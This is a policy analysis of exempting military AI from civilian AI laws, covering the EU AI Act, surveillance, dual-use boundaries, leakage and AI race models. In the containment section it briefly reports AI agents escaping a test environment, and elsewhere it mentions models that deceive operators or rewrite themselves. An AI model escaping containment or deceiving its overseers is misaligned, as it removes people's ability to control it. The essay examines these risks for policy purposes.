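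The Senate's draft defence bill of June 2026 tries to set separate AI rules for the military. It would essentially ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. If Congress passed strong rules of this kind, exempting the military from a civilian AI law would do much less damage. Legislators who plan to write separate military rules should pass them before the exemption or together with it, because the military has little reason to help them pass once it is exempt.

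Exemptions for national security can also increase the state's power over its own citizens. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the rights of civil society groups, argued this in 2022, while the AI Act was still a proposal. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, endorsed its position. ECNL warned that a government could "recycle" a prohibited system by declaring that it served only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that Israel's NSO Group developed for national security. Government agencies later used Pegasus in police work and abused it to spy on ministers, journalists and dissidents. ECNL wanted to delete the national security exclusion from the Act and define "military purposes" more precisely, but legislators kept the exclusion.

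The final Act partly answers this objection because it covers a national security system once someone uses it for police work. That would have covered many of the Pegasus uses ECNL described. But a regulator can only enforce the rule if it learns that the use has changed, and people under secret surveillance can rarely report it. A government could also claim that a dissident threatens national security, and the exclusion would then cover the surveillance unless a court rejected the claim. ECNL and Stop Killer Robots have since warned that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention could let governments use intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security. The convention's human rights condition does not specify how people could find out about such use.

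In January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies may use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own population but accept similar tools against autocracies abroad. A drafter could apply this distinction by exempting foreign operations and leaving domestic ones under the general law. This would protect citizens better than a blanket exemption, but it would do little for foreigners or for citizens whose messages an agency collects along with foreigners' messages.

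A government that exempts its own military may also find it harder to persuade other governments to show restraint. This matters most for a ban on superintelligence, which the sponsors of the US bill want to extend to the whole world. If American companies had to stop developing it but the Pentagon could continue, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted a military monopoly.

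Little direct evidence shows how much this loss of standing would matter. Alberto reports that after Amodei's first essay, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", but the newspaper was objecting to technological barriers and China's exclusion from rule-making, not to a military exemption. Unequal treaties can also succeed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and nearly every other country eventually joined. In return, the five had to promise to negotiate on disarmament, and other members have complained for decades that they have not done enough. An international agreement with an exemption might therefore still be possible, but require more concessions.

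### Harms of use and harms of existence

Casar has warned that superintelligence could kill countless people if "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The case for a military exemption differs greatly depending on whether the danger is human misuse or rogue AI.

A harm of use depends on who uses a system and for what. Emotion recognition at work is one example, because the software harms nobody until an employer uses it on staff. A ban that exempts the army still protects most workers. The army may also have a reason to use the software that a shop lacks, such as identifying which recruits will panic under fire. Legislators can weigh that benefit against the harm to recruits.

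A harm of existence can occur once someone has built the system, whatever its purpose. Loss of control is the main example. An exemption that lets the military build the system leaves people outside the military exposed to the danger the ban was supposed to remove.

A pause with a military exemption could still reduce this danger. Suppose that nine companies and one military laboratory are each building such a system, and that each project has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent, and a pause that stops only the companies cuts it to 2 percent. If each project instead has a 50 percent chance, the same pause cuts the total from over 99 percent to 50 percent. The pause therefore removes a smaller share of the risk when each project is more dangerous, and people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence usually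 think that each project would be very dangerous. The example also assumes that no work passes from the companies to the military laboratory. If some did, the laboratory could then build a more capable and more dangerous system.

Most of the arguments for an exemption are weaker when an AI system is dangerous simply because it exists. A state's responsibility for its own security does not entitle it to endanger its neighbours. The laws of war regulate armed conflict and have little to do with training a system in peacetime. Secrecy can justify keeping an inspection confidential, but someone still needs to check the system if an accident could kill people outside the military. An exemption may win votes for a ban, but it is not worth granting if the exempt project could by itself cause the disaster the ban is meant to prevent.

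The argument about rivals depends on whether anyone can build such a system safely. A country gains nothing by being the first to build a machine it cannot control. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes companies can build powerful AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build such AI first. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If Amodei is right, a careful military project could be safe and useful, and the argument about rivals is a serious one. Even then, the project would need the same tests and time for safety work that he asks of companies.

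Some systems can cause both kinds of harm. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous mainly if someone misuses it, so a military laboratory that develops vaccines might have a good reason to study one under guard, although thieves could still copy it. A model that deceives its operators and rewrites itself is dangerous whoever owns it. A drafter could let the laboratory apply for a licence to study the pathogen model but allow no exception for the self-modifying one.

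### Whether armed forces would contain the danger better

Supporters of a military exemption could reply that armed forces are better than companies at containing dangerous technology. They have guards, security clearances and networks with no connection to the internet. The United States has kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, which a physically isolated network might have prevented. Foreign spies would probably also find it harder to steal from a military site than from a commercial office.

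But a capable AI system, unlike a warhead, might look for weaknesses in the building that holds it. The military's record with other dangerous materials is also mixed. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for years. Staff there believed they had killed the bacteria with radiation, and their tests did not detect that some had survived. Guards and locked doors could not prevent that mistake, because the Army shipped the samples itself.

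Testing is a weak point for military AI too. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's main independent testing office by about half in May 2025, according to War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. War on the Rocks concludes that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. AI companies also have serious safety problems, but Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators.

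Armed forces also want to use what they build, which makes isolation hard to maintain. A system that plans logistics or defends networks has to exchange data with other computers, and each connection gives it a possible way to escape. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier AI, whereas about 80,000 people in the department used AI before its launch. This growth shows how quickly the department spreads a tool it finds useful, although these are ordinary commercial models and their wide use does not show that the Pentagon would handle a superintelligent system carelessly.

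If a government decides that someone must do dangerous research, better containment is a reason to choose a secure military site. It could justify a licence that names the site, limits the work and requires tests by outsiders with security clearances. But it cannot justify exempting the site from those tests, because nobody can choose adequate containment without knowing what the system can do.

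## Drawing the line when the same AI serves soldiers and civilians

Legislators who exempt military AI have to define which AI is military. The definition can depend on who uses a system, what they use it for, what its makers designed it to do, where it operates or who paid for it. The EU chose purpose, which suits software better than the alternatives, but a purpose can change in a day and nobody can identify it by inspecting the software.

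### Five possible boundaries

An exemption by actor covers named bodies, such as the army. It is easy to apply, but armies also hire accountants, run hospitals and fight floods. The exemption would therefore cover software that sorts applications for a cleaning job at a barracks. It would not cover a contractor that flies surveillance drones for the army unless the law named contractors too.

In some EU countries, intelligence services also help the police investigate crimes, and customs officers both collect duties and pursue smugglers. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) therefore classify an agency by the task it is doing. A customs office's program counts as a law enforcement tool if officers use it to detect crimes, but not if they use it only to check tariffs.

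A product-based exemption depends on what the product was designed for. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, exempts products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence (Springlex, 2024). This works well for an encrypted army radio, but on a literal reading the radio would stay exempt after the army sold it to a hospital, because it was developed for defence. Because the exemption also covers modified products, a company could slightly alter an ordinary program for a defence ministry and claim the exemption for that version. A general-purpose model has no design features that would mark it as military.

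Location is a natural way to draw the line for cameras. The AI Act bans most live face recognition by police in publicly accessible spaces, and the European Commission counts the street leading to a border post as such a space, but not the post itself. An officer who carried a face-recognition camera from airport passport control into the arrivals hall would come under the ban. Location is much less useful for software, because a model in a data centre on a military base can answer requests from every police station in the country. When drones or ships watch for migrants at sea, the Commission considers only what the system is for, not whether they are in territorial waters or on the high seas.

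A law could also exempt whatever the defence budget pays for. Auditors can trace money more easily than intentions, but defence budgets pay for a lot of civilian work. The US defence budget has funded breast cancer research since 1992, so this test could exempt a program that reads mammograms. It would not cover a targeting system that a start-up built with private investors' money.

European defence money also goes to companies that serve both markets. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes two projects financed by the European Defence Fund. FaRADAI, an €18 million project, works on AI for military settings where data are scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project, aims to automate the response to cyber incidents on military networks. HENSOLDT takes part in FaRADAI and Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, and both companies develop dual-use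 AI. Neither has explained what stops data and tools from passing between its military and civilian work, and no EU institution tracks the systems once the projects end. Civilian and military budgets are mixing too. A proposal before the European Parliament (2025) would amend five EU funding laws, including the law for the Horizon Europe research programme, to encourage defence investment.

A test based on purpose avoids most of these problems. It keeps the barracks' hiring software under the general law, exempts the contractor's drones and brings the hospital's radio back under the rules. But the people who want the exemption are usually the ones who state the purpose. ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper on early drafts of the AI Act, argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security. The Act's final wording partly deals with this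 by testing the purpose again each time the system changes hands or is put to a new use.

### The EU's "exclusively" test

The amendments to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 kept the military exclusion. The amended *Article 2* still excludes AI systems "where and in so far" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use one's own system.

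The word "exclusively" matters most to the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or uses it under their own name. A company that offers the same product to armies and police forces must make it comply with the Act. An army that buys the product is still exempt for its own military use because of the phrase "where and in so far", which matters most to users.

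The European Commission's draft applies both halves of the test, "exclusively" and "in so far", to a system that police and an intelligence agency share. The system counts as high-risk, so the Act allows it but imposes duties on testing, data quality, documentation and human oversight. The provider has to meet those duties and the police have duties as users, but the intelligence agency has none. If the law contained only "exclusively", the army might lose its exemption by lending a system to the police once, and with only "in so far", a company could argue that its product was exempt to the extent that soldiers bought it.

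A regulator would establish a system's purpose from its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission warns providers that forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system from being classified as high-risk if the rest of their marketing promotes those uses. The same reasoning should apply to a company that labels a product "military only" and then demonstrates it to police chiefs. But the regulator would have to know about the demonstration, and regulators seldom see sales material for secret products.

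ECNL asked whether peacekeepers who use face and emotion recognition on a crowd are pursuing a military purpose. Recital 24 of the final Act answers only part of the question. Under it, a military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for humanitarian purposes, so the Act would cover an army that used its drones to find flood victims. The recital does not mention peacekeeping. In the same week, a single battalion may keep two armies apart, which looks military, and patrol a town at night, which looks like police work. ECNL also asked about companies that develop military software before any government has ordered it. The final wording exempts them if they offer it only for military use, because the exemption no longer depends on the type of entity.

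### A drone system that changes hands

Suppose a company develops an image-recognition system that spots people and vehicles from army drones. The system does one narrow task, so the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not apply. If the company offers it only to armed forces, neither the company nor the army has any duties under the Act. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are still mandatory in practice for defence systems. But an army may test how well the system finds a truck in fog without testing how often it mistakes a child for an adult.

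The army then lends the drones to the border police for a month, to spot people crossing a land border at night and send patrols after them. The Act now applies, because recital 24 covers temporary changes of use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the recital, whoever uses the system for the new purpose, in this case the border police, should make it comply unless it already does. The army stays exempt for its own flights.

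The European Commission lists drones that alert border patrols to people as a high-risk use, even if the system doesn't identify anyone. The border police would probably have a provider's duties as well as a user's, because the Act gives a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. They could not avoid these duties by leaving soldiers at the controls, because the list of high-risk uses reproduced by Springlex (2024) includes systems used "on behalf of" the responsible public authorities. The system would not be high-risk if the police used the drones only to find people drowning at sea and sent the alerts only to rescue coordinators, but it would become high-risk once the same alerts were also used to send out border patrols.

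A police force that did not build the system will find it hard to meet a provider's duties. The army may have classified the training images, or the company may have collected them in ways that civilian rules forbid. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi told Besliu that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) write that a military system put to civilian use would probably be high-risk, and they ask what would guarantee compliance. An army that expects to lend its systems can reduce the problem by requiring the supplier to keep full training records from the start.

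For now the border police have more freedom than the Act's text suggests. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for this kind of high-risk system, and for law enforcement systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then the police mainly have to respect the Act's bans and data protection law. Older systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, and a border force might claim this extra time by arguing that the army had put its system into service years before.

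Finally, the company sells the system to a city that wants to monitor its streets. The company is now the provider of a civilian product and has to make it comply before the sale. The city is a user with lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning trained staff to oversee a high-risk system. How much either must do depends on how the city plans to use the system. Counting the people who cross a bridge would probably not be high-risk, but identifying them by comparing their faces with a database would be. If the city did this live to help the police, it would break the ban on live face recognition unless it met strict conditions and had one of a few permitted aims, such as finding a kidnap victim or preventing a terrorist attack.

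Calling the project research would not exempt the city from the Act. The research exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, although the Act has a special regime for them. As an example of a test the Act covers, the European Commission describes a municipality trying out face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. If the company sold the city only a bridge counter and the city then added face matching, the city would become the provider.

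The company could keep the army's version exempt by selling the city a separate one. A Verfassungsblog article predicts that suppliers serving both markets will develop at least two types of system for this reason. The two versions might still share most of their training data and therefore many of their errors, but only the civilian version would have to meet the Act's standards.

Each step has a responsible party, but a regulator may never learn that it took place. Many national authorities share enforcement of the Act's bans, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and none of them would normally see an army's agreement to lend its drones. The border police would have to register a high-risk system in a non-public part of an EU database, but they would first have to recognise that the Act covered them. A drafter could close this gap by requiring the army to notify the regulator whenever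 it lends or sells a system for civilian use.

### A civilian model adapted for defence

In the reverse case, a defence ministry licenses a general-purpose language model that is already on sale in the EU and adapts it to summarise intelligence reports. Recital 24 puts the ministry's system outside the Act, whether or not the ministry has modified it. The company that supplies the model keeps its duties because it also sells the model to civilians. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The ministry benefits from this work, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test what the ministry adds.

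The ministry is unlikely to become the provider of a new model by adapting the old one. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, a provider's duties would apply only if the ministry placed its version on the market, which it would not be doing if it kept the model to itself.

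The answer is less clear if a company trains a model only for the ministry. Read literally, the military exclusion covers the finished system but not the model, and other parts of the Act support that reading. *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the law should define general-purpose models clearly and set them "apart from" AI systems. It also treats a company's own model as on the market once the company sells a system containing it, so the company could not escape the duties by delivering the model inside a finished program.

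A government would answer that exempting a weapon but regulating the model inside it makes little sense. The sentence in Article 2 on national security competences would help an intelligence service more than an army, because it does not mention military or defence purposes. The text better supports the literal reading, but only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The terms of the contract might settle who has duties for the model before a court has to. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a public authority that has a model developed for it can be the provider. If the ministry commissioned the model, owned it and never supplied it to anyone, it could argue that it was the provider and had never placed the model on the market. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have any duties for the model. If the company owned the same model and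 licensed it to the ministry, the company would be the provider and would have supplied it commercially. A drafter who wants the same result under both contracts can attach the duties to training a model instead of selling it.

### National security and public security

Often an agency keeps the same AI system while the threat changes. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Verfassungsblog points out that EU law describes public security in similar terms, as covering threats to public institutions, essential services and the survival of the population. According to the court, a threat to national security is more serious and more specific. It must be present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and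 permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to watch a railway station after learning of a plan to bomb it. The purpose is national security. Six months later the plotters are in prison, but the agency keeps the system running in case of other crimes. The purpose is now public security and the AI Act should apply, though it would be hard to name the day it changed. Verfassungsblog adds that a supplier cannot apply the distinction when it sells a product, because it does not know which threats its customers will face.

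The court has held that road safety and the organisation of the judiciary are not matters of national security. In 2021 Lithuania declared an emergency because migrants were arriving through Belarus, and refused to consider asylum applications from many people who had crossed the border illegally. The court held in *M.A.* (2022) that a general appeal to public order or internal security could not justify the refusal. It would probably object in the same way if a government called every border crossing an attack on the state in order to exempt the drones in the earlier example.

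The court has been clearer about duties that states impose on private companies. In *Privacy International*, it applied EU law because Britain required phone and internet companies to hand customers' data to its intelligence agencies. On the same day in October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it applied the same reasoning to French and Belgian laws that made companies store data about all their users' communications. The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies.

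The court then ruled out the bulk transfer of data to the agencies, even for national security. It allowed bulk storage only for a limited time, during a serious threat to national security and subject to review by a court or an independent body.

*La Quadrature du Net* also concerned an early form of automated surveillance. French law let the authorities order companies to run programs on their customers' data to detect possible terrorists. The court accepted this only during a serious threat and with independent review, and it required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities acted on it. EU law therefore required human oversight of an algorithm used for national security nearly four years before the AI Act came into force.

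The AI Act, by contrast, exempts national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that does it, so the exemption covers private companies too. Verfassungsblog says this arguably contradicts the court's rulings, which rank above the Act. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more narrowly that the EU's founding treaty did not require the exemption. Their reading is safer because the court was interpreting a privacy directive, and legislators can usually give one law a smaller scope than another. The rulings therefore show that the EU may regulate these companies, but not that it must.

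The rulings still protect people whose data a company handles. If an intelligence agency ordered a phone company to run an AI system on its customers' messages, the AI Act would not apply, but EU privacy law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would. The rulings don't help when no personal data are involved, such as when a company trains a targeting system on pictures of tanks.

### Law enforcement under the Chemical Weapons Convention

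The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also distinguishes by purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack and "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The Convention therefore allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but bans its use as a method of warfare. The AI Act instead exempts soldiers and regulates the police, but applying it requires the same distinction between fighting and policing.

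The convention defines riot control agents as chemicals that irritate or disable people for a short time, but it does not define law enforcement. Governments disagreed about whether police could use stronger chemicals that act on the brain and make people unconscious. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces filled the building with an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl before storming it, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemical.

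One side of the dispute held that the law enforcement exception covered only riot control agents, while the other thought it allowed further chemicals if the types and quantities suited police work. Critics of the wider reading feared that armies could develop new chemical weapons and call the work police research. The convention's members took until December 2021 to decide, by 85 votes to 10, that law enforcement does not include spraying such chemicals as aerosols. Russia and China voted against the decision.

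Soldiers who do police work in wartime raise a similar difficulty. A 1975 US presidential order lets American forces use riot control agents in war for some defensive purposes, including against rioting prisoners of war. Drafters of an AI exemption can expect the same argument over whether a military prison that uses emotion recognition on its inmates is doing law enforcement. They can avoid it by defining law enforcement in the text and saying whether it includes police work by soldiers.

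The convention's test of types and quantities would be harder to apply to AI. An inspector who finds artillery shells filled with tear gas can reject the explanation that they are for riot control. Inspectors can't judge software this way, because the same drone program can serve both the army and the police, and further copies cost almost nothing. The closest equivalent is to check what the software is connected to. An army would struggle to explain why a program bought for the battlefield was searching a city's street cameras and driving licence photographs.

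## Estimating the effect on competition between states and between companies

If a government banned civilian AI development but exempted its armed forces, total AI development would fall. Military development could still grow as idle engineers and chips moved to defence work, and a rival government might then feel more threatened.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is a concept from the economics of pollution rules that cover only some polluters. When the EU charges its steel mills for the carbon they emit, European steel costs more, customers buy some of their steel elsewhere, and foreign mills emit more. The leakage rate is the increase in foreign emissions divided by the cut in European ones. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* estimates that the rate for European steel is 25 to 30 percent, or much higher, unless the industry becomes cleaner. The economist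 Meredith Fowlie simulated a carbon market for California's electricity in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2009). A market that exempted power plants in other states achieved only about a third of the emissions reduction of one that covered them.

The same arithmetic applies to a ban on civilian AI development. Suppose a country spends 90 units a year on civilian AI development and 10 on military development. A ban stops all the civilian work, and 30 percent of the civilian spending, or 27 units, moves to defence. Total spending falls from 100 to 37, but military spending rises from 10 to 37. Even with a leakage rate of 10 percent, military spending would almost double, to 19.

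How much military spending grows depends on the size of the civilian sector as well as on the leakage rate. The growth factor is the ratio of civilian to military spending, multiplied by the leakage rate, plus one. In the example, the ratio is 9 and the leakage rate is 0.3, so military spending becomes 3.7 times as large (9 × 0.3 + 1).

In the United States, the civilian sector is far more than nine times as large as the military one. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres and chips for AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, the first year its budget request had a separate section on the subject. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the companies' figure includes ordinary cloud servers, while the Pentagon's includes the bodies of drones and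 leaves out classified projects and much office software. But the ratio is about 50 to 1, so the gap would still be wide if the defence request were several times larger.

A leakage rate of 30 percent looks unlikely for the United States on these figures, because it would mean $195 billion a year, about a fifth of the defence budget, and Congress would have to vote for it. But even a rate of 2 percent would amount to $13 billion, about as much as the Pentagon's whole request for autonomy. A legislator who is told that leakage will be "only a few percent" should therefore ask how large the military programme is now.

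AI also differs from steel in some ways that lower the leakage rate and others that raise it. Foreign steel mills can sell to the customers that European mills lose, but a defence ministry does not sell chatbots to the public. The extra military work would therefore have to be funded by taxpayers, or by investors who expect the ban to end and want to keep a company alive until then. But a ban would also lower chip prices and engineers' wages. Climate economists describe a similar effect in the oil market, where a cut in some countries' consumption lowers the price and encourages other countries to burn more. If a ban emptied commercial data centres, the Pentagon could rent them at a discount, and its computing power would grow faster than its budget.

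An estimate of how much AI development would move from civilian to military projects should treat money, computing power and staff separately. Computing power would probably move most easily, since a data centre needs little change to serve a new customer. Staff might move least, because some researchers refuse to work on weapons and many researchers at American laboratories are foreigners, who can rarely get a security clearance. If military development were riskier per dollar than civilian development, a fall in total spending would not reduce the danger proportionately.

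### How a rival might respond

A rival government would probably care more about the rise in American military spending from 10 to 37 than about the fall in total spending from 100 to 37, because its generals do not plan around civilian products such as insurance software. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that a state can cause such alarm without meaning to, because many of the steps that make it safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind.

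One of Jervis's examples is the British navy. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut Germany off from its colonies and trade in any quarrel. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but adds that the British often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked from Germany.

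The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. AI models that find software flaws closely fit the second condition. The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos to repair American systems and to look for weaknesses in Chinese ones. If China learned that the NSA's computing budget had quadrupled, it could not tell how much of the increase was for repairs.

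According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that might not survive being cheated has to act at the first sign of danger, instead of waiting to see what its rivals do as a more secure state can. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

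China's response to an American exemption would depend on how much it thinks a lead of a few months matters to armed forces. If it thinks such a lead matters little, China could watch for a while before responding. If it thinks the lead matters a great deal, it would have a reason to start its own military programme as soon as the American law passed, or before.

Jervis also uses a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after the rabbit. A worldwide ban on superintelligence resembles this hunt if every government would rather that nobody built it than build it first. A government that bans civilian development but exempts its own military remains free to build superintelligence, and the others know this. If a government would prefer to be the only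 one with superintelligence, cooperation is even harder, because it would have reason to build it even if it trusted the others not to.

Planners can also make the race look more inevitable than it is by leaving out an option. A 1903 British army memo favoured building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan over letting Russia build one. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. An estimate of a military exemption's effects should include the case in which both militaries stop, even if the estimator thinks it improbable.

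A rival could plausibly welcome the ban despite the exemption, because the US military already uses commercial models in its operations. A Chinese planner could therefore reasonably count all American frontier AI as potential military power, and for that planner the threat falls from 100 to 37. This argument is strongest for general-purpose models, which the military can adopt quickly, and weakest for shopping assistants and similar products.

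But the remaining 37 units would be harder for foreign governments to see. They can buy access to a commercial model and test it, but they have to guess what a classified laboratory has built, and cautious planners guess high. No government has yet banned civilian frontier development while exempting its military, so there is no record of how rivals react. China would probably be more alarmed by an exemption that let the Pentagon take over idle commercial laboratories than by one that held military development at its existing level.

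### A model of the race

The number of competitors matters as well as their hostility. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams that race to develop the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

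Each team in the model values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, which is the same between all teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* per unit. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

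*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ / (*e* × *n*). With µ set at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% | 90% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as µ increases, because capability then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

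The model does not include armies or exemptions, but it can be applied to them. Suppose that three American companies, an American military laboratory and a Chinese military laboratory are racing, with an enmity of 0.5. In the model, the chance of disaster is then 60 percent. A ban that covered only civilians would remove the three companies, and the risk would fall to zero if enmity stayed at 0.5. But the two military laboratories are probably the most hostile pair in the race, and at an enmity of 1 the risk would be 50 percent, only a sixth lower than without the ban.

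A ban could even increase the risk. With three teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 33 percent. If a ban removed the only company and left two military laboratories with an enmity of 1, the risk would rise to 50 percent. Since the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, a ban helps only if the number of teams falls by a larger factor than enmity rises. The model fits this case only loosely, because it gives all teams the same enmity and so cannot represent a race between friendly companies and hostile armies.

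Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. An exemption that moved AI development from public companies into secret laboratories could therefore make the race slightly safer, at least between bitter enemies. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which governments need in order to agree to stop racing.

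When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. If engineers from American companies joined an American military laboratory that was already in front, its lead would grow and it could be more careful. If the ban instead deprived that laboratory of the commercial models it depended on, its lead would shrink and it would take more risks.

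In one case, fewer teams mean more danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent with five teams and 2 percent with two. Both risks are small, so this exception matters less than the effect of enmity.

Nobody knows the real values of enmity or µ, and the model assumes a race with a single winner, so its percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for checking the claim that a ban must make the world safer because it leaves fewer laboratories.

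### Companies that depend on defence contracts

Under a civilian ban with a military exemption, a defence contract could decide whether an AI company stays in business. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but disliked the way it buys. They wanted flexible contracts that they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on, whereas traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance and follow rules that commercial buyers do not use. A company that could sell to banks and hospitals might decide that the paperwork was not worth the trouble, but it would accept the paperwork if a ban closed those markets.

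Some companies could move into exempt military work much more easily than others. A company with cleared staff, secure offices and a current Pentagon contract could reassign its engineers within days, while a start-up without them might wait months for clearances with no income. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the largest laboratories already have a head start. They would also come out of a temporary ban with newer models than competitors that had stopped work. The size of this advantage is hard to predict, but it would be smaller if the Pentagon made more use of "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual procurement rules and that Bowne recommends for AI.

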